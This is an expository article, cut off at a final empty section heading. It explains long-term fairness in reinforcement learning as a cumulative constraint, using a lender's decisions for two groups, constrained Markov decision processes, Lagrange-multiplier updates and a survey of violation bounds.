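# Long-term fairness as a cumulative constraint in reinforcement learning

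## Fairness in each round and fairness over a whole trajectory

Long-term fairness in machine learning concerns repeated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview. Most definitions of algorithmic fairness compare the treatment of two groups at a single moment. But decisions change the people they concern. Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it, so the loans a bank makes this year partly determine who can apply with good prospects next year. A rule that treats two groups alike within each year may therefore widen the gap between them over ten years.

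Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions with lasting effects, can formalize this. The decision-maker looks for the decision rule that yields the highest total reward over the whole sequence while keeping accumulated unfairness under a limit. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) classifies this approach as "cumulative group fairness". It lists several alternatives, including definitions that compare how much effort members of each group must make to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

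### One lender and two groups

Suppose a lender decides once a year on applications from two groups, A and B. In the terms of *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023), the *state* $s$ is the make-up of the population that year: how many people belong to each group, what their credit records look like, and how many of them would repay. The *action* $a$ is the lender's approval rule, such as a cut-off score for each group. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

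After each round the lender collects a reward $r$, which Yin and colleagues set at one minus the lender's loss, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The population then moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability given by the *transition model* $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which the lender often does not know. The states and actions over $H$ rounds make up a *trajectory* with *horizon* $H$, and the total reward along it is the *return*. Yin and colleagues add the rewards up, while many other authors multiply each successive reward by a further factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

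Now for fairness. Suppose that each group sends 100 applicants, and that 40 of those in A and 60 of those in B would repay. The lender approves 30 people from A, of whom 24 would repay, and 40 people from B, of whom 36 would repay. Three common measures give three different verdicts on this one decision:

- Demographic parity means equal acceptance rates. The rates here are 30% and 40%, a gap of 0.1.
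- Equal opportunity means equal acceptance rates among the qualified, which in lending are the people who would repay. The lender approves 24 of 40 in A and 36 of 60 in B. Both come to 60%, so there is no gap.
- Qualification rate parity means equal shares of qualified people. The shares are 40% and 60%, a gap of 0.2, and no choice of cut-off score can alter that this year. Only a change in the population can.

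The lender's chosen measure gives the size of the violation in one round, called the *disparity* $D$, which is 0 at parity and never more than 1. (Yin and colleagues square the gap in acceptance rates, so their $D$ for demographic parity would be 0.01 here, not 0.1.) The *fairness utility* is $g = 1 - D$, which is high when the groups fare similarly.

### Why per-round rules came into doubt

Demographic parity and equal opportunity began as protections for disadvantaged groups. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether the protection survives even a single round of feedback. In their model every applicant has a score $x$ and repays with probability $\rho(x)$. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by $c_+$ and a default changes it by $c_-$, a negative number, so the expected change for a borrower is

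$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1 - \rho(x)).$$

People who get no loan keep the same score. Averaging the individual changes over a whole group gives the change in its mean score, which Liu and colleagues call improvement if it is positive, stagnation if it is zero and decline if it is negative.

A bank that maximises profit under no fairness rule never causes decline in this model, provided that every loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. This is a reasonable assumption for lending, since a bank loses the principal in a default and earns only the interest otherwise. Demographic parity requires the bank to equalise the two groups' acceptance rates. If the disadvantaged group is a small part of the population, the bank sacrifices the least profit by lending more freely to that group and leaving its lending to the large group nearly unchanged. Some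 of the extra loans go to people who will probably default, and if there are enough of these loans, the disadvantaged group's mean score falls.

Equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way, and it can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. When scores within that group are very unequal, a profit-maximising bank may already approve a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's, so equalising the two shares gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans. When the groups make up different shares of the population, both rules can raise the disadvantaged group's mean score by more than profit maximisation does. The definition of either rule is therefore not enough to tell whether it will bring improvement, stagnation or decline.

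Liu and colleagues then ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for white and Black borrowers. Repayment raised a score by 75 points and default lowered it by 150, so a loan raised a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment was above two thirds. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, the bank broke even at an 80% chance of repayment, and demographic parity led it to lend so widely that the Black group's mean score fell. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank broke even at about 91% and lent sparingly to everyone, and demographic parity did not lower the Black group's mean score. Equal opportunity caused no decline in either case.

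The same fairness rule helped or hurt depending on the bank's profit margin. The scores are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the point changes themselves, so the simulation shows that this can happen but does not estimate how often. They also found that fairness rules cause decline in a narrower range of cases if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays.

Because the bank in this model maximises the profit of a single round, the finding leaves open how much of the trouble comes from the fairness rule and how much from the bank's short-sightedness. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies that question with a closely related model. It caps the gap between the groups' mean scores after lending and measures the share of profit a lender must give up to meet the cap. In a single round, the loss can approach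 the whole profit as the cap tightens, even when the two groups start with almost identical scores. Over many rounds, a lender can instead invest by lending to people who are unprofitable today but whose scores rise on average. Once most of them have reached the top of the scale, the lender earns full profit from both groups, and the early losses hardly matter.

The proofs need strong assumptions. In one version, everyone the lender invests in must repay with a probability close to one. In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the investing lender still narrowed the gap even though the repayment probabilities broke one of the assumptions. It also earned more than a short-sighted profit maximiser and more than two lenders that limited the gap in each round. However, *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) identifies a short-term fairness requirement that need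 not conflict with long-term fairness.

### Merit, a limit in every round, a limit on the total

Researchers have carried fairness into reinforcement learning in several ways, and they differ in what they compare and when. The earliest attempt had nothing to do with group rates. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a meritocratic rule. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. A learning algorithm is fair in their sense if, with high probability, it never gives a worse action a higher probability than a better one:

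$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(a \mid s, \text{history}) \ge \Pr(a' \mid s, \text{history}).$$

In hiring, a firm may favour one pool of applicants over another only if the favoured pool is better for the firm in the long run. The rule is based on long-run value because a rule based on immediate reward would forbid every short-term sacrifice.

There is always an optimal policy that satisfies the rule, but learning it can take a long time, because an algorithm that cannot yet tell which of two actions is better has to choose them with equal probability. Jabbari and colleagues show this with a row of $n$ states. The action "right" moves the learner one state along, and "left" sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1, and the learner can find out which only by getting there. Until then it has no grounds for preferring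 "right", so it must choose either action with equal probability at every step, and it needs $n-1$ "rights" in a row to reach the last state. With 20 states that takes about a million steps on average, compared with 19 for a learner that is free to choose "right" every time.

In general, with $k$ actions and $n$ states, an algorithm that obeys the rule needs at least on the order of $k^n$ rounds to guarantee near-optimal behaviour, whereas ordinary learning algorithms need a number polynomial in $n$. The time needed remains exponential in $n$ even if the rule tolerates small differences in the *probabilities* of better and worse actions. Jabbari and colleagues instead relax the rule to tolerate small differences in the *value* of actions, and give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $n$. Its running time is still exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of rounds the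 learner looks ahead, and they prove that this dependence is unavoidable.

The meritocratic rule also addresses a different problem from the one Liu and colleagues raised, because it measures merit by the return to the decision-maker. A lender could satisfy it indefinitely while approving very different shares of A and B, if loans to B pay better. Jabbari and colleagues themselves point out that the rule permits a firm to favour group A whenever A is the better choice and to choose between the groups by coin toss whenever B is.

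A disparity limit in every round goes back to comparing groups. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, state it for a lender that does plan ahead. They follow one randomly drawn applicant from each group, where Yin and colleagues follow the whole population, and write $a_h = 1$ for an approval in round $h$. The lender maximises its expected total reward over $H$ rounds, subject to

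$$\Pr(a_h^A = 1) = \Pr(a_h^B = 1) \quad \text{for every } h = 1, \dots, H.$$

This condition is demographic parity in each round. For equal opportunity, both probabilities are conditional on the applicant being qualified in that round. A lender that must learn the transition model from data cannot meet these equations exactly, so in practice it uses a small tolerance, $D \le d$, in each round. The lender is no longer short-sighted like Liu's bank, but it must still follow the fairness rule in every round. It therefore cannot depart from parity temporarily, however much good that might do later.

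A limit on the expected total disparity allows the lender to have high disparity in some rounds if it offsets it in others.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The mathematical framework for limiting a total predates the fairness literature. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward and a transition model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more quantities that accumulate along the trajectory, each with a limit on its expected total. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book and give its usual form, which is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected total *cost* at or below $d$. In robotics, the cost might be damage or time spent in a dangerous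 place.

Yin and colleagues put fairness in the place of safety. Their problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} g(s_t,a_t)\right] \ge c.$$

Here $c$ is the fairness threshold, and the expectation is over the actions sampled from the policy and the states that result. Most solution methods replace the constraint with a penalty on violations, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier.

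The inequality points upwards because $g$ measures fairness and not unfairness, and here the survey by Gohar and colleagues can mislead. It describes the goal as maximising the cumulative reward while "preserving the fairness violation over time", and then prints the condition $\mathbb{E}[\sum g] \ge c$. Taken at its word, that would oblige a lender to be unfair enough. But the survey defines $g$ as one minus the violation, just as Yin and colleagues do, and the formula is right where the phrase is not. Over $H$ rounds

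$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} g = \sum_{t=1}^{H} (1 - D) = H - \sum_{t=1}^{H} D,$$

so requiring the expected sum of $g$ to be at least $c$ is the same as requiring

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} D(s_t,a_t)\right] \le H - c.$$

This is the usual cost form, with disparity as the cost and $d = H - c$. A higher $c$ means a stricter rule, and $c = H$ demands perfect parity in every round. (The survey's paragraph also runs straight on from the meritocratic rule of Jabbari and colleagues, as though the formulation were theirs. It belongs to Yin and colleagues.)

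With discounting, the sum $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}$ replaces $H$. For ten rounds and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 6.5, so a threshold of 9, which is sensible without discounting, would be impossible to meet. Even without discounting, some thresholds are unattainable. If $D$ is the gap in qualification rates and the groups start 0.2 apart, the first round adds 0.2 to the total gap whatever the lender does, so no $c$ above 9.8 is attainable over ten rounds.

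A designer could also limit a total other than the sum of disparities. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) restates demographic parity as equal average cumulative rewards for members of the two groups. Under that version, a year that favours A can cancel a year that favours B. This can't happen in the sum of $D$, because a disparity is never negative, whichever group it favours.

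### Ten rounds with a threshold of nine

Let $H = 10$ and $c = 9$, so total disparity may be at most 1.0. The obvious per-round counterpart is a limit of 0.1, which also adds up to 1.0 over the 10 rounds. To set chance aside for now, suppose the lender knows exactly what disparity each policy will produce.

| Disparity by round | Total disparity | Sum of $g$ | At most 0.1 in every round? | Sum of $g$ at least 9? |
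|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in all ten rounds | 1.0 | 9.0 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 in rounds 1 and 2, then 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | no | yes |
| 0 in rounds 1 to 8, then 0.5 in rounds 9 and 10 | 1.0 | 9.0 | no | yes |
| 0.2 in all ten rounds | 2.0 | 8.0 | no | no |

A steady disparity of 0.1 meets both the per-round limit of 0.1 and the total limit of 1.0. A disparity of 0.5 for two rounds followed by parity has the same total but breaks the per-round limit. Any schedule that stays within 0.1 in each round also stays within 1.0 in total, so replacing the per-round limit with the total limit keeps every policy the lender could already use and adds others. The lender's best return can therefore only stay the same or rise.

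The case for the looser rule depends on how the lender uses the additional policies it allows. The lender might lend far more freely to one group for two years, until that group's credit records catch up, and then treat both groups alike at little cost. Yin and colleagues' central hypothesis is that a learner can give up short-term reward to steer the population to a better equilibrium. If the population doesn't respond that way, the looser rule permits two years of unfair lending without the later benefit.

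Without discounting, the cumulative constraint ignores the order in which disparities occur. Eight rounds of parity followed by two of heavy disparity satisfy it as easily as the reverse. A lender with a ten-round horizon also faces no penalty for leaving the population unequal afterwards, because the sum stops at round ten. Discounting makes this worse by giving later disparities less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a disparity of 0.5 in each of the first two rounds adds 0.95 to the discounted sum, while the same disparity in the last two rounds adds only about 0.41.

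Someone whom the lender turned down in year one gains nothing from parity in year five unless they apply again. Jabbari and colleagues had this worry about learning algorithms. They required fairness in every round because "forgiving" unfairness during learning "may badly mistreat the training population", and they could not see how to relax the requirement for even a small fraction of decisions without exposing a correspondingly small part of the population to discrimination. They left open whether some relaxation could improve performance and still forbid discrimination. A limit on total unfairness is one candidate, but the objection about early applicants fully applies to it.

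### An average over trajectories

The constraint applies to the *expected* total, which is an average over all the trajectories that could occur under the policy, so any single trajectory may exceed the limit.

Suppose that a lender's first decision determines the rest of the trajectory. A cautious approval rule leads to a total disparity of 0.6 and a return of 5, and a bold one leads to a total disparity of 1.4 and a return of 7. If the cap is 1.0, the bold rule exceeds it. A policy that chooses each rule with probability one half has an expected total disparity of 1.0 and an expected return of 6, which is the highest return any mixture of the two can achieve within the cap. This is why the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, as Kushwaha and colleagues note. But the constraint limits only the expected total, so half the time the population still experiences a total disparity of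 1.4. Even a policy that never randomises can meet the constraint and still exceed the cap on some trajectories, if a recession or a run of defaults raises the disparity on those while others stay well below the cap.

Total damage can vary widely between episodes even when its average meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which one action earns a unit of reward but causes a unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. If the expected damage may be at most 5, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time, which makes the average exactly 5. But one episode in six has no damage, about a third have more than 5 units, and roughly one in seven have more than 10.

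Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the alternatives side by side. With disparity as the cost, a designer can limit the expected total, $\mathbb{E}[\sum D] \le H - c$. The designer can limit the expected disparity in each round separately, $\mathbb{E}[D(s_t,a_t)] \le d_t$ for every $t$, which still allows unlucky trajectories. Or the limit can hold for the total on every trajectory, apart from a set of probability zero:

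$$\Pr\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} D(s_t,a_t) \le H - c\right] = 1.$$

For the lender with the cautious and the bold rule, this last condition excludes the coin toss and leaves only the cautious rule, so the return drops from 6 to 5.

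## A small lending problem solved with a Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit on total disparity into a penalty for disparity. A problem with only two policies shows how the penalty works and how it can fail some of the people affected.

Suppose a bank opens branches in one town after another. The towns all start out alike, and in each the bank follows one lending policy for an *episode* of ten rounds. Policy A brings a return of 10 and a total disparity of 4. Policy B brings a return of 6 and a total disparity of 1. Here A and B are policies, not groups of applicants. Total disparity may be at most 2, so in the earlier notation $H = 10$ and $c = 8$.

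If the bank chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its expected return is $6 + 4p$ and its expected total disparity is $1 + 3p$. The limit requires $p \le 1/3$, and the return rises with $p$, so the best choice is $p = 1/3$, with a return of about 7.33. Always choosing A exceeds the limit and always choosing B returns only 6, so no deterministic policy is optimal.

The earlier lender with a cautious and a bold rule also did best by randomising. Bai, Aggarwal and Gattami (2020), in *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, point out that standard Q-learning can't learn a randomised policy, because it estimates the value of each action and then always takes the best one.

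### From a limit to a price

The *Lagrangian* subtracts from the return a charge of $\lambda$ for each unit by which total disparity exceeds the limit $d$, here 2:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} D(s_t,a_t)\right] - d\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Now imagine an opponent who sees the bank's policy and picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without end and drive $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy stays below the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, and $L$ is simply the return. The bank's constrained problem is therefore the same as the max-min problem

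$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Swapping the order makes the problem easier. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda D$ and no constraint. In general the swapped problem, $\min_\lambda \max_\pi L$, can have a higher value than the original. *Strong duality* means that the two values are equal, and it holds for CMDPs in which some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. For the bank,

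$$L = 6 + 4p - \lambda(3p - 1) = 6 + \lambda + p\,(4 - 3\lambda).$$

When $\lambda$ is below 4/3, the best reply is to use only A, and $L = 10 - 2\lambda$. When it is above 4/3, the best reply is to use only B, and $L = 6 + \lambda$. $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 4/3$, where it equals 7.33, the same as the best return found directly. The two values match because the bank can randomise between A and B. If it had to use only A or only B, its best permitted return would be 6, while the swapped problem would still give 7.33.

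The multiplier also measures how much more the bank would earn per unit increase in the limit. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.3 would let the bank raise $p$ by 0.1 and earn 0.4 more, or 4/3 per unit of disparity.

Fixing the charge at 4/3 is not a substitute for the constraint. At that charge A, B and every mixture of them score 4.67, so a bank that maximises the penalised return has no reason to choose the one-third mixture. At a slightly lower charge it would always choose A, and at a slightly higher one always B. For the same reason, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the constrained problem with a fixed penalty in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*.

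*Slater's condition* is the assumption that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Policy B does, with a margin of 1. The condition keeps the optimal multiplier finite. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, state that it is at most the difference between the best permitted return and the return of the policy with the margin, divided by the margin. Here that bound is $(7.33 - 6)/1 = 4/3$, which equals the optimal multiplier. A learning algorithm can then search for the multiplier within a fixed interval. If the limit were 0.5, no policy could meet it, and an algorithm that raised the multiplier after every violation would raise it forever. The assumption is most fragile when the fairness threshold is strict, because a limit close to the lowest attainable disparity leaves almost no margin.

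### Running the update

In practice the bank does not know the right price and adjusts it after each episode. Let $v_k$ be the expected total disparity of the policy in episode $k$, minus the limit. The update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\, v_k\},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is gradient descent on the swapped problem: the slope of $L$ in $\lambda$ is $-v_k$, so lowering $L$ means raising $\lambda$ when disparity is over the limit and reducing it when disparity is under. Linear programming would solve so small a problem outright, but the update also works in large problems, and L-UCBFair, the algorithm of Yin and colleagues, uses it for a population whose reactions are unknown.

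Start at $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 0.5$, and let the bank choose whichever policy has the higher return after the charge.

| Episode | $\lambda$ | Score of A ($10 - 4\lambda$) | Score of B ($6 - \lambda$) | Choice | $v_k$ | Soft violation so far | Hard violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | A | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | A | +2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | B | −1 | 3 | 4 |
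| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | B | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | A | +2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | B | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | B | −1 | 2 | 6 |

After one extra A, the choices repeat as A, B, B without end. The last two columns use the definitions that Zhou and colleagues give, with $[z]_+$ standing for the larger of $z$ and 0:

$$\text{soft}(K) = \left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\right]_+, \qquad \text{hard}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[v_k\right]_+ .$$

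Unlike hard violation, soft violation gives credit for episodes under the limit. As long as the multiplier does not hit zero, it is proportional to soft violation, with $\lambda_{K+1} = \eta \sum v_k$. The multiplier is at most 2 here, so soft violation is at most 4. Hard violation rises by 2 in every cycle. After 301 episodes the bank has chosen A 101 times, and its soft violation is 2 while its hard violation is 202. Judged by averages, the method has worked, since soft violation is small and the average return of 7.34 is almost exactly the optimum.

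A smaller step doesn't help. With $\eta = 0.1$, the bank starts with seven As in a row and then falls into the same cycle. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, saw a similar pattern in simulations on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five rounds. They tested a method like the bank's, which finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every episode, and the more common *primal-dual* kind, which moves the policy a small step towards it. Both kept breaking the constraint, and changing the step size affected the speed of the oscillations but not their size.

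In every third town of the cycle, the total disparity is 4, twice the limit. In the soft total, this is offset by the next two towns, where the bank treated other people more equally than the rule required. Zhou and colleagues describe soft violation as the standard measure for budgets and long-run averages. It makes sense there because a bank that overspends one year can save the next. But applicants refused in one town, like those refused in an early round, gain nothing from fairness elsewhere. Hard violation is therefore the more relevant measure for a fairness constraint, unless the same people are present in both the good and the bad episodes.

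### Steadying the final policy

The classical guarantee for these methods applies to a *mixture policy*, which stores every policy used during learning and draws one at random. The bank would draw from a long list of As and Bs, one third of them A. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing all the policies takes a lot of memory and that any single policy drawn may violate the constraints badly. Practitioners usually deploy the last policy produced, which for the bank is either A or B, depending on when the algorithm stops.

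Research has therefore turned to *last-iterate convergence*, which means that the latest policy itself approaches the best return and the limit. Müller and colleagues obtain it by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\right).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ rewards the policy for staying random, so the bank no longer jumps from always choosing A to always choosing B when $\lambda$ crosses 4/3. The term in $\lambda^2$ pulls $\lambda$ slightly towards zero and damps its swings. With $\tau = 0.1$, the bank's problem has a single fixed point, at $p \approx 0.378$ and $\lambda \approx 1.35$, and small enough steps will reach it.

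At that point the expected total disparity is 2.135, slightly over the limit, because the added terms shift the solution as well as steadying it. Reducing $\tau$ brings the solution closer to the limit but weakens the damping, and this trade-off makes the proven rates slow. Müller and colleagues prove that, when the transition model is unknown, hard violation over $K$ episodes grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. The average violation per episode therefore goes to zero, and so does the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any given amount. But even with a leading constant of 1, the bound guarantees an average violation of 0.1 only after about $10^{14}$ episodes. Their simulations did much better than the bound, though they chose the parameters by trial rather than from the theory.

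In the bank's problem, a steady policy would not have spared the unlucky towns. The ideal last iterate chooses A with probability one third in every town, so a third of the towns still get policy A, the same share as in the cycle. Its hard violation is still zero, because hard violation, like the constraint itself, depends only on expected disparity.

The benefit appears when the policy randomises many times within an episode. Suppose A produces a disparity of 0.4 per round and B 0.1, and the population does not react to either. If the bank draws between them separately in each of the ten rounds, the expected total is still 2, but the total varies less. It exceeds 3 in only about 2% of towns, compared with 33% when one draw settles all ten rounds. Last-iterate results therefore protect people better where a policy makes many small random choices than where one early choice determines the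 rest.

### What the faster methods assume

Before the regularised method, *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had reached a rate of $\sqrt{K}$ without cancellation. However, its algorithm has to start from a known policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin, and it requires a lot of computation.

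Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reach the same rate more cheaply by letting the multiplier take only two values. It is zero when the current policy appears to meet the limit and a large number when it doesn't. For the bank their formula gives a large value of 11, so the score is

$$6 + 4p - 11\,[3p - 1]_+ .$$

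This score rises by 4 per unit of $p$ until $p$ reaches one third, then falls by 29 per unit, so it peaks exactly at the optimum. The bank cannot use disparity below the limit to offset later violations. The algorithm gradually improves its policy against this score. Its guarantee covers the sum over episodes but not the latest policy.

A third approach tightens the limit during learning. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combine the regularised Lagrangian with a safety margin that starts large and shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$, where $t$ is the episode number. They chose this schedule so that, after an initial period, the margin covers the learning error in each episode. Earlier methods with margins only made the sum of the margins cover the sum of the errors, so slack in some episodes could offset violations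 in others. The margin lowers the bank's return. If the bank aimed for a disparity of 1.7 instead of 2, it would choose A with probability 0.23 and its return would fall by 0.4.

Zuo and colleagues' hard violation stays nearly constant however many episodes follow, but the constant may be large. It includes an initial period in which the proof allows the worst possible violation in every episode, and that period lengthens steeply with the size of the problem. In their experiments, they multiplied the theoretical margin by $10^{-5}$ because it was too conservative to use. Violations then stayed near zero, while the two comparison methods continued to oscillate.

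All these results are for problems with finitely many states, but credit scores and incomes in a real town vary continuously. Zhou and colleagues study *low-rank* CMDPs, in which a small number of hidden features determines the transition probabilities. The algorithm must try actions at random to discover these features, so the policy it carries out, which is the one applicants face, differs from the one it recommends. The table shows how regret and hard violation grow over $K$ episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms.

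| Method | States | Regret | Hard violation | Covers the latest policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | finite list | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | finite list | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | no |
| Zuo and colleagues | finite list | $K^{5/6}$ | nearly constant | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, recommended policy | continuous | $K^{3/4}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | no |
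| Zhou and colleagues, policy carried out | continuous | $K^{7/8}$ | $K^{7/8}$ | no |

Episodes that beat the best permitted return also don't reduce the regret in the first three rows, but they do in the regret used by Zhou and colleagues. Their rates rest on strong assumptions. The true transition model must belong to a finite set of candidates, and the algorithm must be able to sample states as they would occur under a given policy. A lender could do this in a simulator but would struggle to do it in a real town. Their $K$ counts rounds of such sampling and leaves out the steps needed to reach the sampled states. They also say that their bounds do not guarantee that each episode is safe during learning.

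Every method in the table relies on Slater's condition, and the three for finitely many states need the size of the margin to set their parameters. A lender that doesn't know how a population will react would have to guess that margin.

Other recent work reaches a good final policy in fewer updates. Lu and colleagues treat discounted problems in which the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. For an error of $\epsilon$, their simplest method needs about $1/\epsilon^{5}$ policy updates, and a careful choice of starting policy reduces this to $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. The corresponding method of Müller and colleagues, for problems with a fixed horizon, needs $1/\epsilon^{10}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and constants ignored, Lu and colleagues' faster method needs about 3,000 updates, compared with ten billion for Müller and colleagues' method. Lu and colleagues also remove an assumption common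 in earlier proofs, that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. In lending, that assumption would mean that a town could begin in any condition, including ones that only decades of lending could produce.

Tran and colleagues keep the harder setting, in which the algorithm must explore an unknown environment. They reduce the number of episodes needed from about $1/\epsilon^{14}$ to $1/\epsilon^{6}$ when the set of states is finite, and extend the guarantee to large problems whose transitions depend linearly on known features. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is still a million episodes, ignoring constants, which is far more than the number of towns any bank serves. These bounds show that the oscillation can be eliminated, but they are too loose to estimate how many people a lender would treat unfairly before that happens.

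### One multiplier for each group

The problem so far has had one constraint. With several, each gets its own multiplier, and the Lagrangian subtracts one penalty per constraint. This becomes difficult when the groups overlap. A lender that treats men and women equally, and Black and white applicants equally, may still treat Black women badly. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there can be $2^d$ intersectional groups, more than a million for 20 attributes, and updating a separate multiplier for each would take too long.

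*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) avoids going through every group by treating the problem as a game between a learner, which chooses policies, and a regulator, which chooses the multipliers. The regulator can put the whole penalty on the group with the largest shortfall. The method needs an ordinary reinforcement learning solver for the learner and an optimiser that finds this group for the regulator. If groups are defined by combinations of attributes, the number of calls to these two subroutines grows only polynomially with the number of attributes. For arbitrary groups, the paper uses a simpler procedure in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. This procedure eventually converges, but exponentially slowly in the worst case.

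Their constraint requires each group's expected total reward to reach a minimum $\alpha$, but it does not limit the disparity between groups. They prefer this to requiring equal rewards because a policy can equalise rewards by making the better-off group worse off. When $\alpha$ is as high as possible for the worst-off group, every group does at least as well as under any policy that equalises rewards.

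They tested the simpler procedure on a small network in which a learner moves from node to node. Well-connected nodes gave a reward of 0.3 per step and the others 0.2 or 0.1, and each reward went to the node's group. Without constraints, the best policy moves to a well-connected node and stays there. With a minimum average reward of 0.04 per group, the learned mixture of policies visited all parts of the network and met the minimum for every group after a few iterations. Higher minimums brought the groups' rewards closer together and lowered the total reward. But the experiment had only three groups, which did not overlap, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work with a million groups.

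The result is again a distribution over policies, and Eaton and colleagues recognise that a single policy drawn from it might violate the constraints badly. They propose replacing each constraint $h \le 0$ with $\max\{0, h\} \le 0$, so that slack under one policy cannot offset a violation under another. But in their formulation $h$ is already averaged over the distribution, and their appendix notes that exactly the same distributions satisfy both versions. If the bank chooses A one third of the time, for example, its average excess is zero and it passes either test. Ruling out this mixture requires taking the positive part for each policy before averaging, which gives an excess of $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 0.67$. Only policy B then remains, much as a limit on every trajectory left the earlier lender only its cautious rule, and the bank loses 1.33 per episode by using it.

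### The same update with neural networks

The multiplier update is simple enough to add to almost any deep reinforcement learning system. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) uses it to share work fairly among three simulated hospital workers resuscitating a patient together. It measures fairness with Jain's index, which equals 1 when everyone has completed the same number of tasks and falls as the work becomes more uneven. The constraint is cumulative. It requires the expected discounted sum of the threshold minus the index to be at most zero, so steps above the threshold can offset steps below it. Strong duality in the paper's analysis depends on convexity, which neural networks generally lack, so the evidence that the method works is experimental.

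With a threshold of 0.85, the index averaged 0.93 at the end of an episode, compared with 0.33 without a fairness term, and the team succeeded about as often (86% against 83%). But the multiplier finished every run at its cap of 20, where it stops adjusting and acts as a fixed penalty. A conventional fixed penalty of 30 produced an index of only 0.47, so the size of the penalty alone cannot explain the improvement. At a threshold of 0.75, Ekpo and colleagues report that the constraint was satisfied 99% of the time, yet the index averaged 0.67 at the end of an episode, below the threshold.

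## Loans with few applicant types: known and unknown transition probabilities

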